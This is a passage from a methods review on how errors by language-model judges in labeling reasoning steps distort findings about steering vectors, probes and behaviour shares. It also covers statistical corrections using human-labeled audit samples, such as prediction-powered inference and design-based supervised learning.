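Interventions on activations test the computation more directly, but they can damage it. Li, Yang and colleagues removed the direction for the answer word from the activations at one layer. In the most affected case, 11 of 20 responses switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They tried four strengths and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. Some of the responses collapsed into repeated fragments of the answer word. To show that a model checks its work internally,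 an intervention would have to stop the model from correcting planted errors while leaving its other calculations and its writing intact.

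## How labeling errors change interpretability findings

A judge that mislabels one step in twenty can leave one finding almost unchanged and produce another where there is no real effect. The result depends on how the researcher uses the labels and which steps the judge gets wrong. For most kinds of claim, simple averaging is enough to calculate how the errors change the finding. The calculations here assume that every step has one correct label, and they use invented figures unless a study is named.

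### Shares of a behavior

A judge's count of a behavior includes the real cases it finds and the other steps it flags by mistake:

$$\text{observed share} = \pi r + (1-\pi)f$$

Here $\pi$ is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of steps outside the category that the judge wrongly flags. The observed share equals the base rate whenever the judge wrongly flags as many steps as it misses.

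Suppose 100 of 1,000 reasoning steps are checks, and the judge finds 70 of them but wrongly flags 30 of the other 900 steps. Its total of 100 checks is correct, although 60 of its labels are wrong. A researcher could confidently report the share of steps that are checks, but the flagged steps would be poor examples for a steering vector because 30% of them aren't checks.

When a behavior is rare, missed cases and false positives seldom cancel out, because far more steps lack the behavior than show it. If the behavior occurs in 50% of steps, a judge with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate will label 47.5% of steps as showing it. If the behavior occurs in only 2% of steps, the same judge will label 6.7%.

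Comparisons between models can hold despite labeling errors if *r* and *f* are the same for both. The observed difference then equals the true difference multiplied by *r* − *f*, which is 0.85 for this judge. If model A backtracks in 5% of its steps and model B in 1%, the judge will label 9.25% and 5.85% of their steps as backtracking. The difference shrinks only from 4 percentage points to 3.4, but the ratio falls from 5 to 1.6. Claiming that A backtracks more often than B is therefore much safer than claiming how many times as often.

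A comparison between two models is unreliable if the judge's error rates differ between them, which is called differential error. Suppose model A backtracks in 6% of its steps and model B in 4%, and the judge catches 90% of those steps in both. But B starts many ordinary sentences with "Wait", so the judge wrongly flags 5% of B's other steps and only 2% of A's. The judge then labels 7.3% of A's steps and 8.4% of B's as backtracking, so B wrongly appears to backtrack more than A.

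In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) showed how much the pattern of errors matters by simulating 10,000 patient records. In the simulation, a drug raised the log-odds of a side effect by 1.0, and three imaginary annotators labeled which records mentioned the side effect.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85% | 0.62 |
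| Misses 25% of cases with the drug, 1% without | 94% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of cases with the drug, 30% without | 94% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator came closest to the true value. The other two were equally accurate but erred in opposite directions, so accuracy over the whole sample would not have revealed either problem. A researcher comparing two reasoning models needs the judge's precision and recall for each model.

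Length is one likely cause of differential error, especially when the label applies to a whole trace. *The Value Axis* (2026) compares activations between responses with and without backtracking, and counts a response as backtracking if it contains any of 13 phrases, including "Wait", "Actually" and "Hmm". By this rule, 1,584 of 4,550 responses to competition math questions contained backtracking. About 83% of these ran past 2,000 tokens, compared with 45% of the others. Real backtracking makes a response longer, but a longer response is also more likely to contain one of the phrases by accident. If the chance is 2% for every 100 tokens, an accidental match occurs in about 10% of 500-token responses and 40% of 2,500-token responses. Some of the difference in activations between the two groups could therefore come from length.

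### Differences between categories

Labeling errors also distort comparisons between categories, such as Bogdan and colleagues' comparison of how much planning and computing sentences affect the final answer. Let *P* be the judge's precision for a category, and *m* the share of the remaining steps that belong to the category but that the judge missed. If the mislabeled steps are typical of their true category, then

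$$\text{observed difference} = (P-m)\times\text{true difference}$$

Suppose that replacing a planning step changes the answer 20% of the time and replacing a computing step changes it 10% of the time. If 30% of the steps labeled planning are really computing, and 10% of those labeled computing are really planning, the measured averages become 17% for planning and 11% for computing. Random labeling errors have shrunk the difference from 10 points to 6. Such errors can hide a difference, but they can't reverse it unless the judge does worse than chance.

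The judge's errors are more dangerous when they are related to the quantity being measured. Suppose there are 200 planning steps and 800 computing steps, and the steps in each category change the answer 10% of the time on average. The judge labels 95% of the steps correctly, but it labels 50 computing steps as planning because much of the later text builds on them. Those 50 steps change the answer 30% of the time. The steps labeled planning now average 14% and the steps labeled computing 8.7%, although the two categories are equally influential. A judge that reads the whole trace could easily make such errors, since the later text shows which steps turned out to matter.

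Missed cases can do the same damage, and they are harder to notice. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and then compared pay. The model hardly ever labeled an on-site job as remote, so anyone who checked a sample of the jobs it flagged would have found few errors. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, often because a long posting mentioned remote work only once. Long postings tend to be for better-paid jobs, and the remote jobs the model missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it found. The estimated pay premium for remote work was about 9% with the model's labels and about 15% after correction.

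Farahat then varied the errors to find out which ones caused the bias. Removing the misses eliminated it, while removing the false positives changed nothing. Choosing the same number of misses at random eliminated two-thirds of the bias, so most of it came from which jobs the judge missed rather than how many. A larger sample wouldn't have helped. In 200 resamples as large as the original, none of the 95% intervals based on the raw labels contained the corrected value.

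Checks in reasoning traces could have the same problem. A judge might find every check that begins "Let me verify" but miss most unannounced ones. If the unannounced checks correct more errors, the researcher will underestimate how much checking helps, even though nearly every step the judge labels as a check is one. Labeling 80,000 steps would not remove this bias, and the narrow error bars would make the result look more certain than it is.

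### Steering vectors

In the method of Venhoff and colleagues, a steering vector is the average activation over the steps labeled with a behavior minus the average over all text. Call it $\mathbf{v}$ if every label is right and every step counts equally. Now suppose the judge has precision *P*, and its false flags are a random sample of all the other steps. The vector becomes

$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{P-\pi}{1-\pi}\,\mathbf{v}$$

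Random false flags shorten the vector from the overall average to the labeled average but don't change its direction. The overall average is a mixture of the behavior's average and the average of everything else, so all three lie on one line, and random false flags move the labeled average along that line towards the average of everything else. With a precision of 0.65 and a base rate of 2%, the vector keeps 64% of its length.

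If the judge flags as many steps as truly belong to the category, this factor equals Cohen's kappa. Observed agreement is then $1-2\pi(1-P)$ and chance agreement is $1-2\pi(1-\pi)$, so kappa is $(P-\pi)/(1-\pi)$. A kappa of 0.64 for a single category therefore means that the factor is 0.64, provided the errors are random.

Venhoff and colleagues rescale every vector to the length of the average activation, which removes the shrinkage. Random variation between examples is still larger relative to the signal, however. If a vector has shrunk to 64% of its original length, the researcher needs about 2.4 times as many examples (1/0.64²) to estimate its direction equally precisely. Random misses only reduce the number of examples, because the subtracted average covers all the text whether or not the judge labeled it correctly.

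Real judges tend to confuse particular categories, however. If all the false flags come from one other category with its own vector $\mathbf{w}$, the result is

$$\mathbf{u} = P\,\mathbf{v} + (1-P)\,\mathbf{w}$$

This vector points in a different direction from $\mathbf{v}$. If $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ are equally long and at right angles, the cosine of the angle between $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ is

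$$\cos\theta = \frac{P}{\sqrt{P^2+(1-P)^2}}$$

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles. At a precision of 0.65, the cosine is 0.88, an error of about 28 degrees. The table compares the two kinds of error for a behavior with a base rate of 2%.

| Precision | Random false flags: length kept | False flags from one category: angle |
|---|---|---|
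| 0.90 | 90% | 6° |
| 0.80 | 80% | 14° |
| 0.65 | 64% | 28° |
| 0.50 | 49% | 45° |

At a precision of 0.65, the vector contains more than half as much of the other category's direction as of the intended one. Rescaling the vector changes both parts by the same factor, so it can't correct the error in its direction. Researchers therefore need to know how many false positives there are and which categories they come from.

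Labeling errors can tilt one behavior's vector toward another's, and the resulting similarity can be mistaken for a fact about the model. Venhoff and colleagues found a moderate similarity between their vectors for uncertainty and backtracking, which they attribute to models often expressing doubt before changing their approach. That is plausible, but labeling errors could produce the same similarity. If 35% of the steps labeled backtracking only expressed uncertainty, the two vectors would have a cosine of about 0.47, even if the true directions were at right angles and every uncertainty label was correct.

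A judge that consistently misses one kind of backtracking can also change the vector's direction. If it finds only the backtracking that starts with "Wait", the vector computed from its labels represents announced backtracking rather than backtracking in general. The judge's precision could still be 100%, because precision doesn't count missed steps.

### Experiments with corrupted labels

*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tested similar effects by deliberately damaging the data for steering vectors. The study covered six behaviors, such as power-seeking and survival instinct, in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Each vector came from 800 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair showed the behavior and the other did not.

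In one experiment, Anderson and colleagues swapped the labels in some of the pairs. Because the vector is an average over the pairs, swapping a share *e* of them should multiply it by 1 − 2*e*, leaving 60% of its length when 20% of the pairs are wrong and 20% when 40% are. As expected, the vector mostly got shorter and changed little in direction. Steering became much weaker for most behaviors once more than 20% of the pairs were wrong. Replacing examples with random strings of characters also shortened the vector, though by much less, and had almost no effect on its direction.

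Mislabeled examples from another behavior changed the steering vector's direction, as the formula for a single confused category predicts. Steering could then induce the other behavior as well. The mislabeled examples weakened the intended behavior when the two behaviors' vectors pointed in roughly opposite directions, but sometimes improved steering towards it when the vectors were similar, although the other behavior still increased.

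Steering generally still worked well when up to 10 to 20% of the data was bad. That is reassuring for a judge with a precision of 0.8 or 0.9, but at a precision of 0.65, 35% of the examples are bad. The experiments also used separate answers, half of which showed the behavior, whereas backtracking is a rare event within a longer text.

Anderson and colleagues also tried an average that gives less weight to unusual examples. It usually restored most of the lost performance, but it was unreliable when the two behaviors had similar vectors. In one case, it gave less weight to the correct examples and moved the vector closer to the wrong behavior. Backtracking and uncertainty are similar enough that researchers should be wary of using this method to separate them.

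Even perfectly accurate labels don't guarantee that the vector represents what the researcher intended. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied models that classified statements as following from a premise ("entailment") or conflicting with it ("contradiction"). One small Llama model almost never answered "contradiction". The researchers built a vector from the difference between its successes and failures, and it appeared to fix the problem completely when they applied it only to the rules the model had failed on.

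They then applied the vector to rules that the model already handled well, where the right answer was "entailment". Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model answered "contradiction" to many of these questions too. The vector mainly promoted the word "contradiction", because success and failure had coincided with different answer words. A backtracking vector could have the same flaw if most of its examples begin with "Wait". Applying it to problems where the model plainly doesn't need to change its approach would show whether it still makes the model write "Wait".

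### Probes

Probes tolerate random errors well in one respect. If the judge's mistakes depend only on a step's true category, and *p* is the probability that a step belongs to the category given its activations, the probability that the judge flags the step is

$$f + (r-f)\,p$$

The chance that the judge labels a step as backtracking rises with *p*, the probability that the step is backtracking. A probe trained on enough of the judge's labels therefore still ranks the steps in the right order, but its cut-off will be wrong. If the judge has a recall of 0.65 and a false-positive rate of 0.7%, a step that is 70% likely to be backtracking has only a 46% chance of being labeled as such, so a probe that flags steps above 50% would miss it.

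Labeling errors make a probe's score harder to interpret. Suppose the judge's precision and recall are both 0.65. A probe that finds every true case and nothing else would have an F1 of only 0.65 against the judge's labels, while a probe that reproduced those labels, mistakes included, would have an F1 of 1. When researchers compare two probes on a judge's labels, the one with the higher score may be worse at detecting the behavior.

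### When steering changes the measurement

To measure the effect of a steering vector, researchers compare text the model wrote with and without steering. Steering changes the writing, so it can also change how often the judge or keyword count makes mistakes. The measured effect then combines a change in the model's behavior with a change in the error rate.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) published some of the figures needed to see how labeling errors change findings. They had GPT-4o label backtracking in 300 traces from an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, and built a vector from the activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each instance. They then added the vector to the model's activations as it wrote, and measured backtracking by counting words such as "wait" and "hmm". In an appendix, they compared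 a search for "wait" with GPT-4o's labels, sentence by sentence, at four steering strengths. Backtracking made up less than 2% of sentences on average.

| Steering strength | Precision of keyword | Recall of keyword | Keyword count ÷ GPT-4o count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.4% | 64.9% | 1.02 |
| 4 | 62.5% | 66.7% | 1.07 |
| 8 | 48.1% | 68.0% | 1.41 |
| 12 | 47.7% | 62.9% | 1.32 |

The last column is recall divided by precision, which equals the keyword count divided by GPT-4o's count. Without steering, more than a third of the keyword's hits are wrong according to GPT-4o's labels, but the keyword misses almost as many sentences as it wrongly flags, so the two counts are almost equal. At strength 12, these errors no longer cancel, and the keyword count is about a third higher than GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o's count tripled between no steering and strength 12, the keyword count would almost quadruple.

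The drop in precision has two possible explanations. Steering may make the model write "wait" more often without changing course, in which case the keyword count exaggerates the effect. Or GPT-4o may miss more of the real backtracking in steered text. Ward and colleagues read some of the keyword hits themselves and judged about 83% to be genuine backtracking. They also noticed that GPT-4o sometimes gave backtracking another label, such as uncertainty estimation. This supports the second explanation, but they don't report how many sentences they read or give separate figures for each steering strength. If the 83% held at every strength, GPT-4o would have wrongly rejected at least 20% of the keyword hits without steering and at least 35% at strength 12. If it held only for unsteered text, many of the additional hits under steering could be uses of "wait" without a change of course.

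The direction of their main result is probably correct, because this vector increased "wait" much more than several others they tried for comparison. The exact size of the increase is less certain, because even random noise in the activations noticeably raised the share of "Wait".

Ward and colleagues also report that the vector induces backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the ordinary Llama model it was trained from. This finding depends more heavily on the keyword, because the ordinary model could change its approach without ever writing "wait", and the keyword would miss every case. Their comparison with GPT-4o covered only the reasoning model, so it can't rule this out.

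### One judge for training and scoring

The risk of a misleading result is greatest when the same judge selects the examples used to build a steering vector and then scores the vector's effect, as GPT-4o probably did for Venhoff and colleagues. Suppose the judge labels both real changes of approach and empty uses of "Wait" as backtracking. Suppose also that steering raises real changes of approach from 2% to 3% of sentences, and empty uses of "Wait" from 1% to 6%. The judge's labels would show backtracking tripling, from 3% to 9%, when it had actually increased by half.

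This error grows as the judge includes more empty "Waits" among the examples, because the vector then produces more of them and the judge counts them. A scorer that ignored the word would find the smaller increase. Researchers should therefore choose a scorer that responds to different features of the text than the first judge does. Ward and colleagues used GPT-4o to choose the examples and a keyword to score the result. This is better than using GPT-4o for both, but GPT-4o probably also relies on "wait" to some extent.

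The problem extends beyond reasoning traces. *MetaSteer* (2026) notes that steering studies usually rely on a single frontier model as the judge, sometimes from the same model family that supplied the training or evaluation data. Such a judge may favor behavior typical of its family.

*Genesis Steering* (2026) used a judge from a different family than the steered models and compared its labels with those from a specialized classifier and a search for phrases like "I cannot help". On 45,200 responses to harmful requests, the judge and the classifier agreed 94.9% of the time on whether the model had complied, with a kappa of 0.74. On 28,400 responses to harmless requests, the judge labeled 46.3% as refusals, while the phrase search labeled 34.4% as refusals.

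These two rates and the reported agreement of 85.2% imply that the judge alone found a refusal in about 13.4% of the harmless cases and the search alone in about 1.5%. Most of the gap probably comes from refusals that don't use a standard phrase, though the judge may also have counted some unhelpful answers as refusals. If steering makes refusals more or less explicit, the two scorers will give different estimates of its effect.

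*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) checked its language-model judges against people on steered text. Three people assessed whether each of 200 steered responses showed a given reasoning strategy more explicitly than the unsteered version. The judges matched them 82% of the time overall and 83% for backtracking. The backtracking figure comes from only 40 responses, so its 95% interval runs from about 71 to 95%. The question also favors visible signs of a strategy, so both people and the judges might see more explicit backtracking in a response with many empty "Waits".

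### Wrong conclusions in social science

The best evidence on how often labeling errors change a conclusion comes from the social sciences. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from 21 datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto was economically left- or right-wing. They had 18 models label the texts, with at least five prompts per task. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for instance that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing positions than Labour ones.

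For each hypothesis, the researchers ran the same statistical test twice, once with human labels and once with a model's labels. They counted the result from the model's labels as wrong if it showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels showed one, or showed a significant difference in the opposite direction. Even the best models' labels led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time.

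That 31% is an average of two error rates. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one in 26% of cases. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels showed none in 32% of cases and the opposite difference in 4%. The smallest models had an overall error rate of about 50%, close to the 53% for labels assigned at random. The rate also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humor to more than 65% for some judgments of ideology and framing.

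High accuracy made wrong conclusions less likely but didn't rule them out. Some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. On several tasks, models did worse than a simulated labeler with the same F1 and purely random errors, which suggests that their mistakes were related to the groups being compared. Estimates of effect size were even less reliable. When GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by about 40% on average, and only 2.7% of these estimates were within 10% of the figure from the human labels.

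The 31% partly reflects a strict definition of "wrong". If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the conclusion counts as wrong, although the evidence is almost the same. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold. The test with human labels is also an estimate, and may sometimes have missed a real difference that the test with the model's labels detected. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so the models labeled clearer cases than they would in most studies.

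### Newer evidence

The newest models in that study, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, date from spring 2025. Newer work has looked at similar problems, partly with later models. Yang and Wang used labels from eight models to reanalyze two published studies, one of which was a trial of a reading program with 5,494 schoolchildren, whose essays human graders had scored. Scores from all eight models showed that the program improved writing, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the human scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones did not give the estimate closest to 0.44.

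The other study had found that Russian state television was more likely to mention Russian officials in connection with good economic news than with bad. Two of the eight models reversed this result. The pair of models with opposite results disagreed on half of the news fragments, so they had probably understood the category differently. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) found similar instability when three frontier models rated how exposed different jobs are to AI. The models' average ratings differed by a factor of 3.6. An estimated US county-level effect was either negative and significant or positive and not significant, depending on the model.

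Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, are more optimistic. They had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and the three researchers labeled the same texts without discussing them. Twelve of the models agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other, and the exception was an older, weaker model. The models also disagreed most on the texts that people disagreed on, and a clearer codebook raised agreement among people and between people and models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that many apparent model errors reflect ambiguities in the text or the codebook, and that human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence.

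This weakens the assumption that a difference from human labels is an error, and suggests that current judges do better than those Baumann and colleagues tested. But it doesn't give a new figure to replace the 31%, because a judge can agree with people as often as people agree with each other and still lead to wrong conclusions by resolving ambiguous cases in favor of one group. If 10% of a model's steps could be labeled either checking or computing, its measured share of checking can vary by up to 10 percentage points even if every label is defensible.

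### What carries over to reasoning traces

The same risk applies to claims that one model backtracks or plans more than another, because these claims compare how often a label appears in two groups of texts, as the hypotheses in Baumann and colleagues do. The judge's error rate may be more likely to differ between the groups when the texts are reasoning traces, since each model has its own phrasing and layout, and a steered model writes differently from an unsteered one. Choosing the judge or prompt after seeing the results is just as risky here. By picking the right combination of model and prompt, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none.

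The 31% figure depends on the size of the effects, the number of texts and the 0.05 threshold, so it does not carry over to other settings. Many differences between reasoning models and ordinary ones are large, such as the gap in self-correction in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*. A judge would need very different error rates for the two groups to create a gap that large. Smaller differences, such as those between two reasoning models from the same family, are much more vulnerable to labeling errors.

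Steps in the same trace also depend on one another more than tweets do, so 1,000 steps from ten traces provide less independent evidence than 1,000 separate texts.

The social science results are of little use for estimating how often labeling errors lead to wrong conclusions about steering vectors and probes, because none of these studies used labels to select activations. A steering experiment can succeed with labels that are too inaccurate for comparing shares. For example, a judge that misses half of all backtracking steps at random underestimates their share by half, but the resulting vector still has the right direction. If the judge also mislabels an equal number of uncertainty steps as backtracking, the share is exactly right, but the vector is off by 45 degrees, assuming the vectors for the two behaviors are equally long and at right angles.

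## Using a human-labeled sample to correct the results

Researchers can correct many of these distortions if people label a random subset of the steps, called the audit sample. The corrections adjust only the share, difference or regression result calculated from the judge's labels and leave the individual labels unchanged.

### Drawing the audit sample

Every step in the corpus needs a known, nonzero chance of entering the audit sample. The chances can differ from step to step, as long as the researcher records them and weights each audited step by one divided by its chance of selection. Steps that people happened to read while refining the prompt can't serve as the audit sample, because nobody knows how many other steps they represent.

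Equal chances are wasteful when a behavior is rare. Suppose a judge has flagged 2,000 of 100,000 steps as backtracking. A simple random sample of 500 steps would contain only about ten flagged ones. The researcher instead draws 200 flagged and 300 unflagged steps, and people find backtracking in 130 of the flagged steps and 3 of the unflagged ones. The estimated number of backtracking steps in the corpus is

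$$2{,}000\times\frac{130}{200} + 98{,}000\times\frac{3}{300} = 1{,}300 + 980 = 2{,}280$$

or 2.3%. Each of the three misses represents 327 steps, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged steps, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.5 to 4.1%. Even if people had found no misses, the judge could still have missed up to 1% of the unflagged steps. (This is the "rule of three": the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of steps checked.)

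Neyman allocation, a standard rule, sets each group's sample size in proportion to the group's size times the spread of the errors within it. In this example, it would assign about 45 of the 500 readings to flagged steps and 455 to unflagged ones. A flagged step would still be five times as likely to be sampled as an unflagged one, but the researcher would learn much more about misses.

Farahat recommends a pilot of 150 to 300 records, both flagged and unflagged, followed by a second round where the pilot finds that errors do the most damage. In the study of job postings, the first 350 readings found about 22 misses for every false positive, and misses accounted for about 91% of the bias. For backtracking, the unflagged steps most worth reading are probably those that the judge labeled as uncertainty and those that a second judge flagged. The other unflagged steps still need some chance of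 being selected.

The design effect applies to audited steps too, and reduces the effective sample size to

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where *n* is the number of audited steps, and *m* and $\rho$ are again the number per trace and the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.1, 500 steps provide as much information as 172 independent ones if they come from 25 traces, and as much as 455 if they come from 250. If a corpus contains several traces for each problem, the researcher should treat the problem as the cluster and resample whole problems to calculate the interval.

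Taking two steps from every selected trace also makes steps in short traces more likely to be sampled. A step in a 20-step trace is 20 times as likely to enter the sample as one in a 400-step trace. Without weights, the results would mostly describe short traces.

The coders shouldn't see the judge's labels, because people who edit existing labels tend to keep any that are defensible. They also shouldn't know which model wrote a trace, or the outcome that the study relates to the labels. When one person in Farahat's study coded job postings with the salary visible, the relationship between "remote" labels and pay was about three times as steep as when the same person coded them blind, though the evidence for this difference is only suggestive. Farahat also has two readers code each record independently and quote the phrase that decided the label. A written rule settles their disagreements,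 and records with too little information to decide count as undetermined. Farahat then reports the corrected results under two assumptions: that undetermined postings are not remote, or that they have the status given in a structured data field, where one exists.

### Correcting a share

The error rates in this example come from Li and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4.1 with human labels. Suppose the judge labels 28.4% of the steps in a very large corpus "Verify". People label 500 of these steps, drawn independently, and call 20.3% of them "Verify". Of the 500 steps, 9.9% are false positives (only the judge calls them "Verify") and 1.8% are misses (only people do).

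The oldest correction inverts the judge's error rates. If *q* is the share that the judge flags, *r* its recall and *f* its false-positive rate, the true share is

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

Here recall is 18.5 / 20.3 = 0.911 and the false-positive rate is 9.9 / 79.7 = 0.124, so the corrected share is (0.284 − 0.124) / (0.911 − 0.124) = 20.3%.

Inversion assumes that the judge has the same error rates in the corpus as in the data used to measure them, which is risky when the rates come from another study. In the ThinkARM data, GPT-4.1 labeled 855 of 7,799 sentences (11.0%) "verify", while people labeled 14.7%. Inverting GPT-4.1's share with the rates above would give −1.9%. When a behavior is rare, inversion is also sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If a judge with 90% recall flags 6.7% of steps, the corrected share is 2.0% with a false-positive rate of 5%, but 3.1% with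 a rate of 4%.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids error rates altogether. It takes the judge's average over the whole corpus and adds the average difference between the human label and the judge's label in the audit sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} J_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(H_i - J_i)$$

*J* is the judge's label and *H* the human label, each 1 for "Verify" and 0 otherwise. *N* is the number of steps in the corpus and *n* the number in the audit sample. The average of *H* − *J* is 1.8 − 9.9 = −8.1 points, so the corrected share is 28.4 − 8.1 = 20.3%. PPI assumes that the audit sample is a random sample of the corpus and that the human labels are right, but the judge's errors can follow any pattern. If some steps had a higher chance of selection, the researcher weights the differences to compensate.

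Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(J)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(H-J)}{n}$$

For a very large corpus, the left term is close to zero. The variance of the difference is 0.099 + 0.018 − 0.081² = 0.110, which gives a 95% margin of 1.96 × √(0.110 / 500), or 2.9 points. Labeling another million steps with the judge would not reduce this margin. If the claim is about math problems in general, however, the left term stays large even with a million steps when they come from only nine problems.

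The tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human average and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's average in the corpus and in the sample:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar H_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\bar J_{\text{corpus}} - \bar J_{\text{sample}})$$

Suppose the audit sample happened to contain too many checks, so that the judge flagged 30.4% of it and people flagged 21.9%. The judge flags only 28.4% of the corpus, which suggests that 21.9% is too high. Plain PPI sets the weight λ to 1, so it subtracts the full 2-point difference between the judge's two rates. The best weight for a very large corpus is the covariance between human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. When labels are either 0 or 1, this equals the amount by which a flag raises the chance that a step is a check. In the worked example, 65% of the flagged steps and 2.5% of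 the unflagged ones are really checks, so the best weight is about 0.63. The estimate for this sample is then 21.9 − 0.63 × 2 = 20.6%.

In the worked example, the judge flags the same share of the sample and the corpus, so λ doesn't affect the estimate. It does reduce the margin:

| Method | Share of "Verify" | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 28.4% | Close to 0, but wrong |
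| Human labels alone | 20.3% | ±3.5 points |
| Inversion, error rates from the same 500 steps | 20.3% | ±3.6 points |
| PPI | 20.3% | ±2.9 points |
| Tuned PPI | 20.3% | ±2.5 points |

Inversion does no better than the human labels alone here, so it is mainly useful when the error rates come from elsewhere and there is good reason to trust them. With human labels alone, a margin of 2.5 points would require about 990 steps, so adding the large corpus helps about as much as doubling the human sample.

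Chen and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for this gain. When the corpus is much larger than the audit sample, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, which is 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and "Verify". They also note that no other unbiased method can get more precision from the same yes-or-no labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in checking between two models similar to this example, a researcher would need about 1,430 independently sampled steps per model with tuned PPI, or about 2,820 with human labels alone. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 130 steps per model with tuned PPI. Each model needs its own audit sample because the judge's error rates may differ between them.

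For rare behaviors, plain PPI can be worse than ignoring the judge. Suppose a behavior makes up 2% of steps, and the judge has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. With 500 audited steps, human labels alone give a margin of error of 1.2 points. Plain PPI gives 1.9 points, because the judge's many false positives add more noise than the corpus removes. Tuning lowers the weight on the judge's labels to 0.27 and the margin to 1.1 points. However, the researcher has to estimate that weight from the audit sample, and the estimate is unreliable when the sample contains only a few cases of the behavior.

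### Correcting a regression

A researcher may also want to know whether checks become more common later in a trace, allowing for how long each step is. Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Naoki Egami and colleagues developed in 2023, is a correction for regressions like this. It gives every step an adjusted value,

$$\tilde H_i = \hat g_i + \frac{b_i}{s_i}\,(H_i - \hat g_i)$$

and then runs the regression on these values. Here $\hat g_i$ is a prediction of the human label from the judge's label and other features of the step, such as its position. $b_i$ is 1 if people labeled the step and 0 if they didn't, and $s_i$ is its chance of entering the audit sample.

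Suppose a step has a 1% chance of being audited and a predicted value of 0.7. If nobody audits it, it keeps that value. If people audit it and find that it isn't a check, its value becomes 0.7 + 100 × (0 − 0.7) = −69.3. That number makes no sense as a label for one step, but the average over the two possibilities is 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.01 × 69.3 = 0, which is the right label. The regression only needs the averages to be right.

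The predictions come from a small statistical model that learns from one part of the audit sample and predicts the labels of steps in the other, and vice versa. Steps from the same problem should stay in the same part. DSL assumes that the sampling probabilities are known and the human labels are correct. A poor prediction model makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it in large samples.

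*LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) applied PPI and DSL to 594,690 steps from solutions to 11,267 math problems. GPT-5-mini (version 5.4, according to the appendix) rated each step as sound or unsound. These labels describe correctness rather than function, so the results may not carry over to labels like planning or checking. People had already rated every step, so the researchers could give each method a few hundred human ratings and compare its regression coefficients with those from all the human ratings. The table shows the typical error of the coefficients over 30 repetitions.

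| Human ratings available | Human ratings alone | DSL |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.09 | 0.84 |
| 486 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 1,182 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 2,875 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

DSL also beat PPI with 200 and 486 ratings. Its sevenfold advantage over human ratings alone at 200 is less impressive because only about 17 of those 200 steps would be unsound, too few for a stable regression with several variables. A regression on GPT-5-mini's uncorrected ratings had an error of 0.79, and DSL did no better with 200 human ratings. From about 500 human ratings, DSL was clearly better than the uncorrected ratings. With 2,875, the human ratings alone did better than DSL, which Murugaboopathy and colleagues attribute to extra noise from their fixed prediction model.

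Clustering the standard errors by problem made them 3 to 3.5 times as large, as if the 1,000 steps contained about as much information as 100 independent ones. This increase is surprisingly large, because few steps should share a problem in a simple random sample of steps from 11,267 problems. The sample may have come from far fewer problems, or the unclustered standard errors may have been too small.

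The study also estimated which types of step tend to follow each other when both are sound. This requires human ratings for both steps in a pair, but a random sample of 1,000 single steps from this corpus would contain fewer than two neighboring pairs on average. The researchers therefore sampled 1,000 neighboring pairs, and DSL reduced the overall error in the table of transitions by nearly two-thirds. Other studies that make claims about sequences of labels also need to sample neighboring steps together.

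### Correcting the judge's prompt

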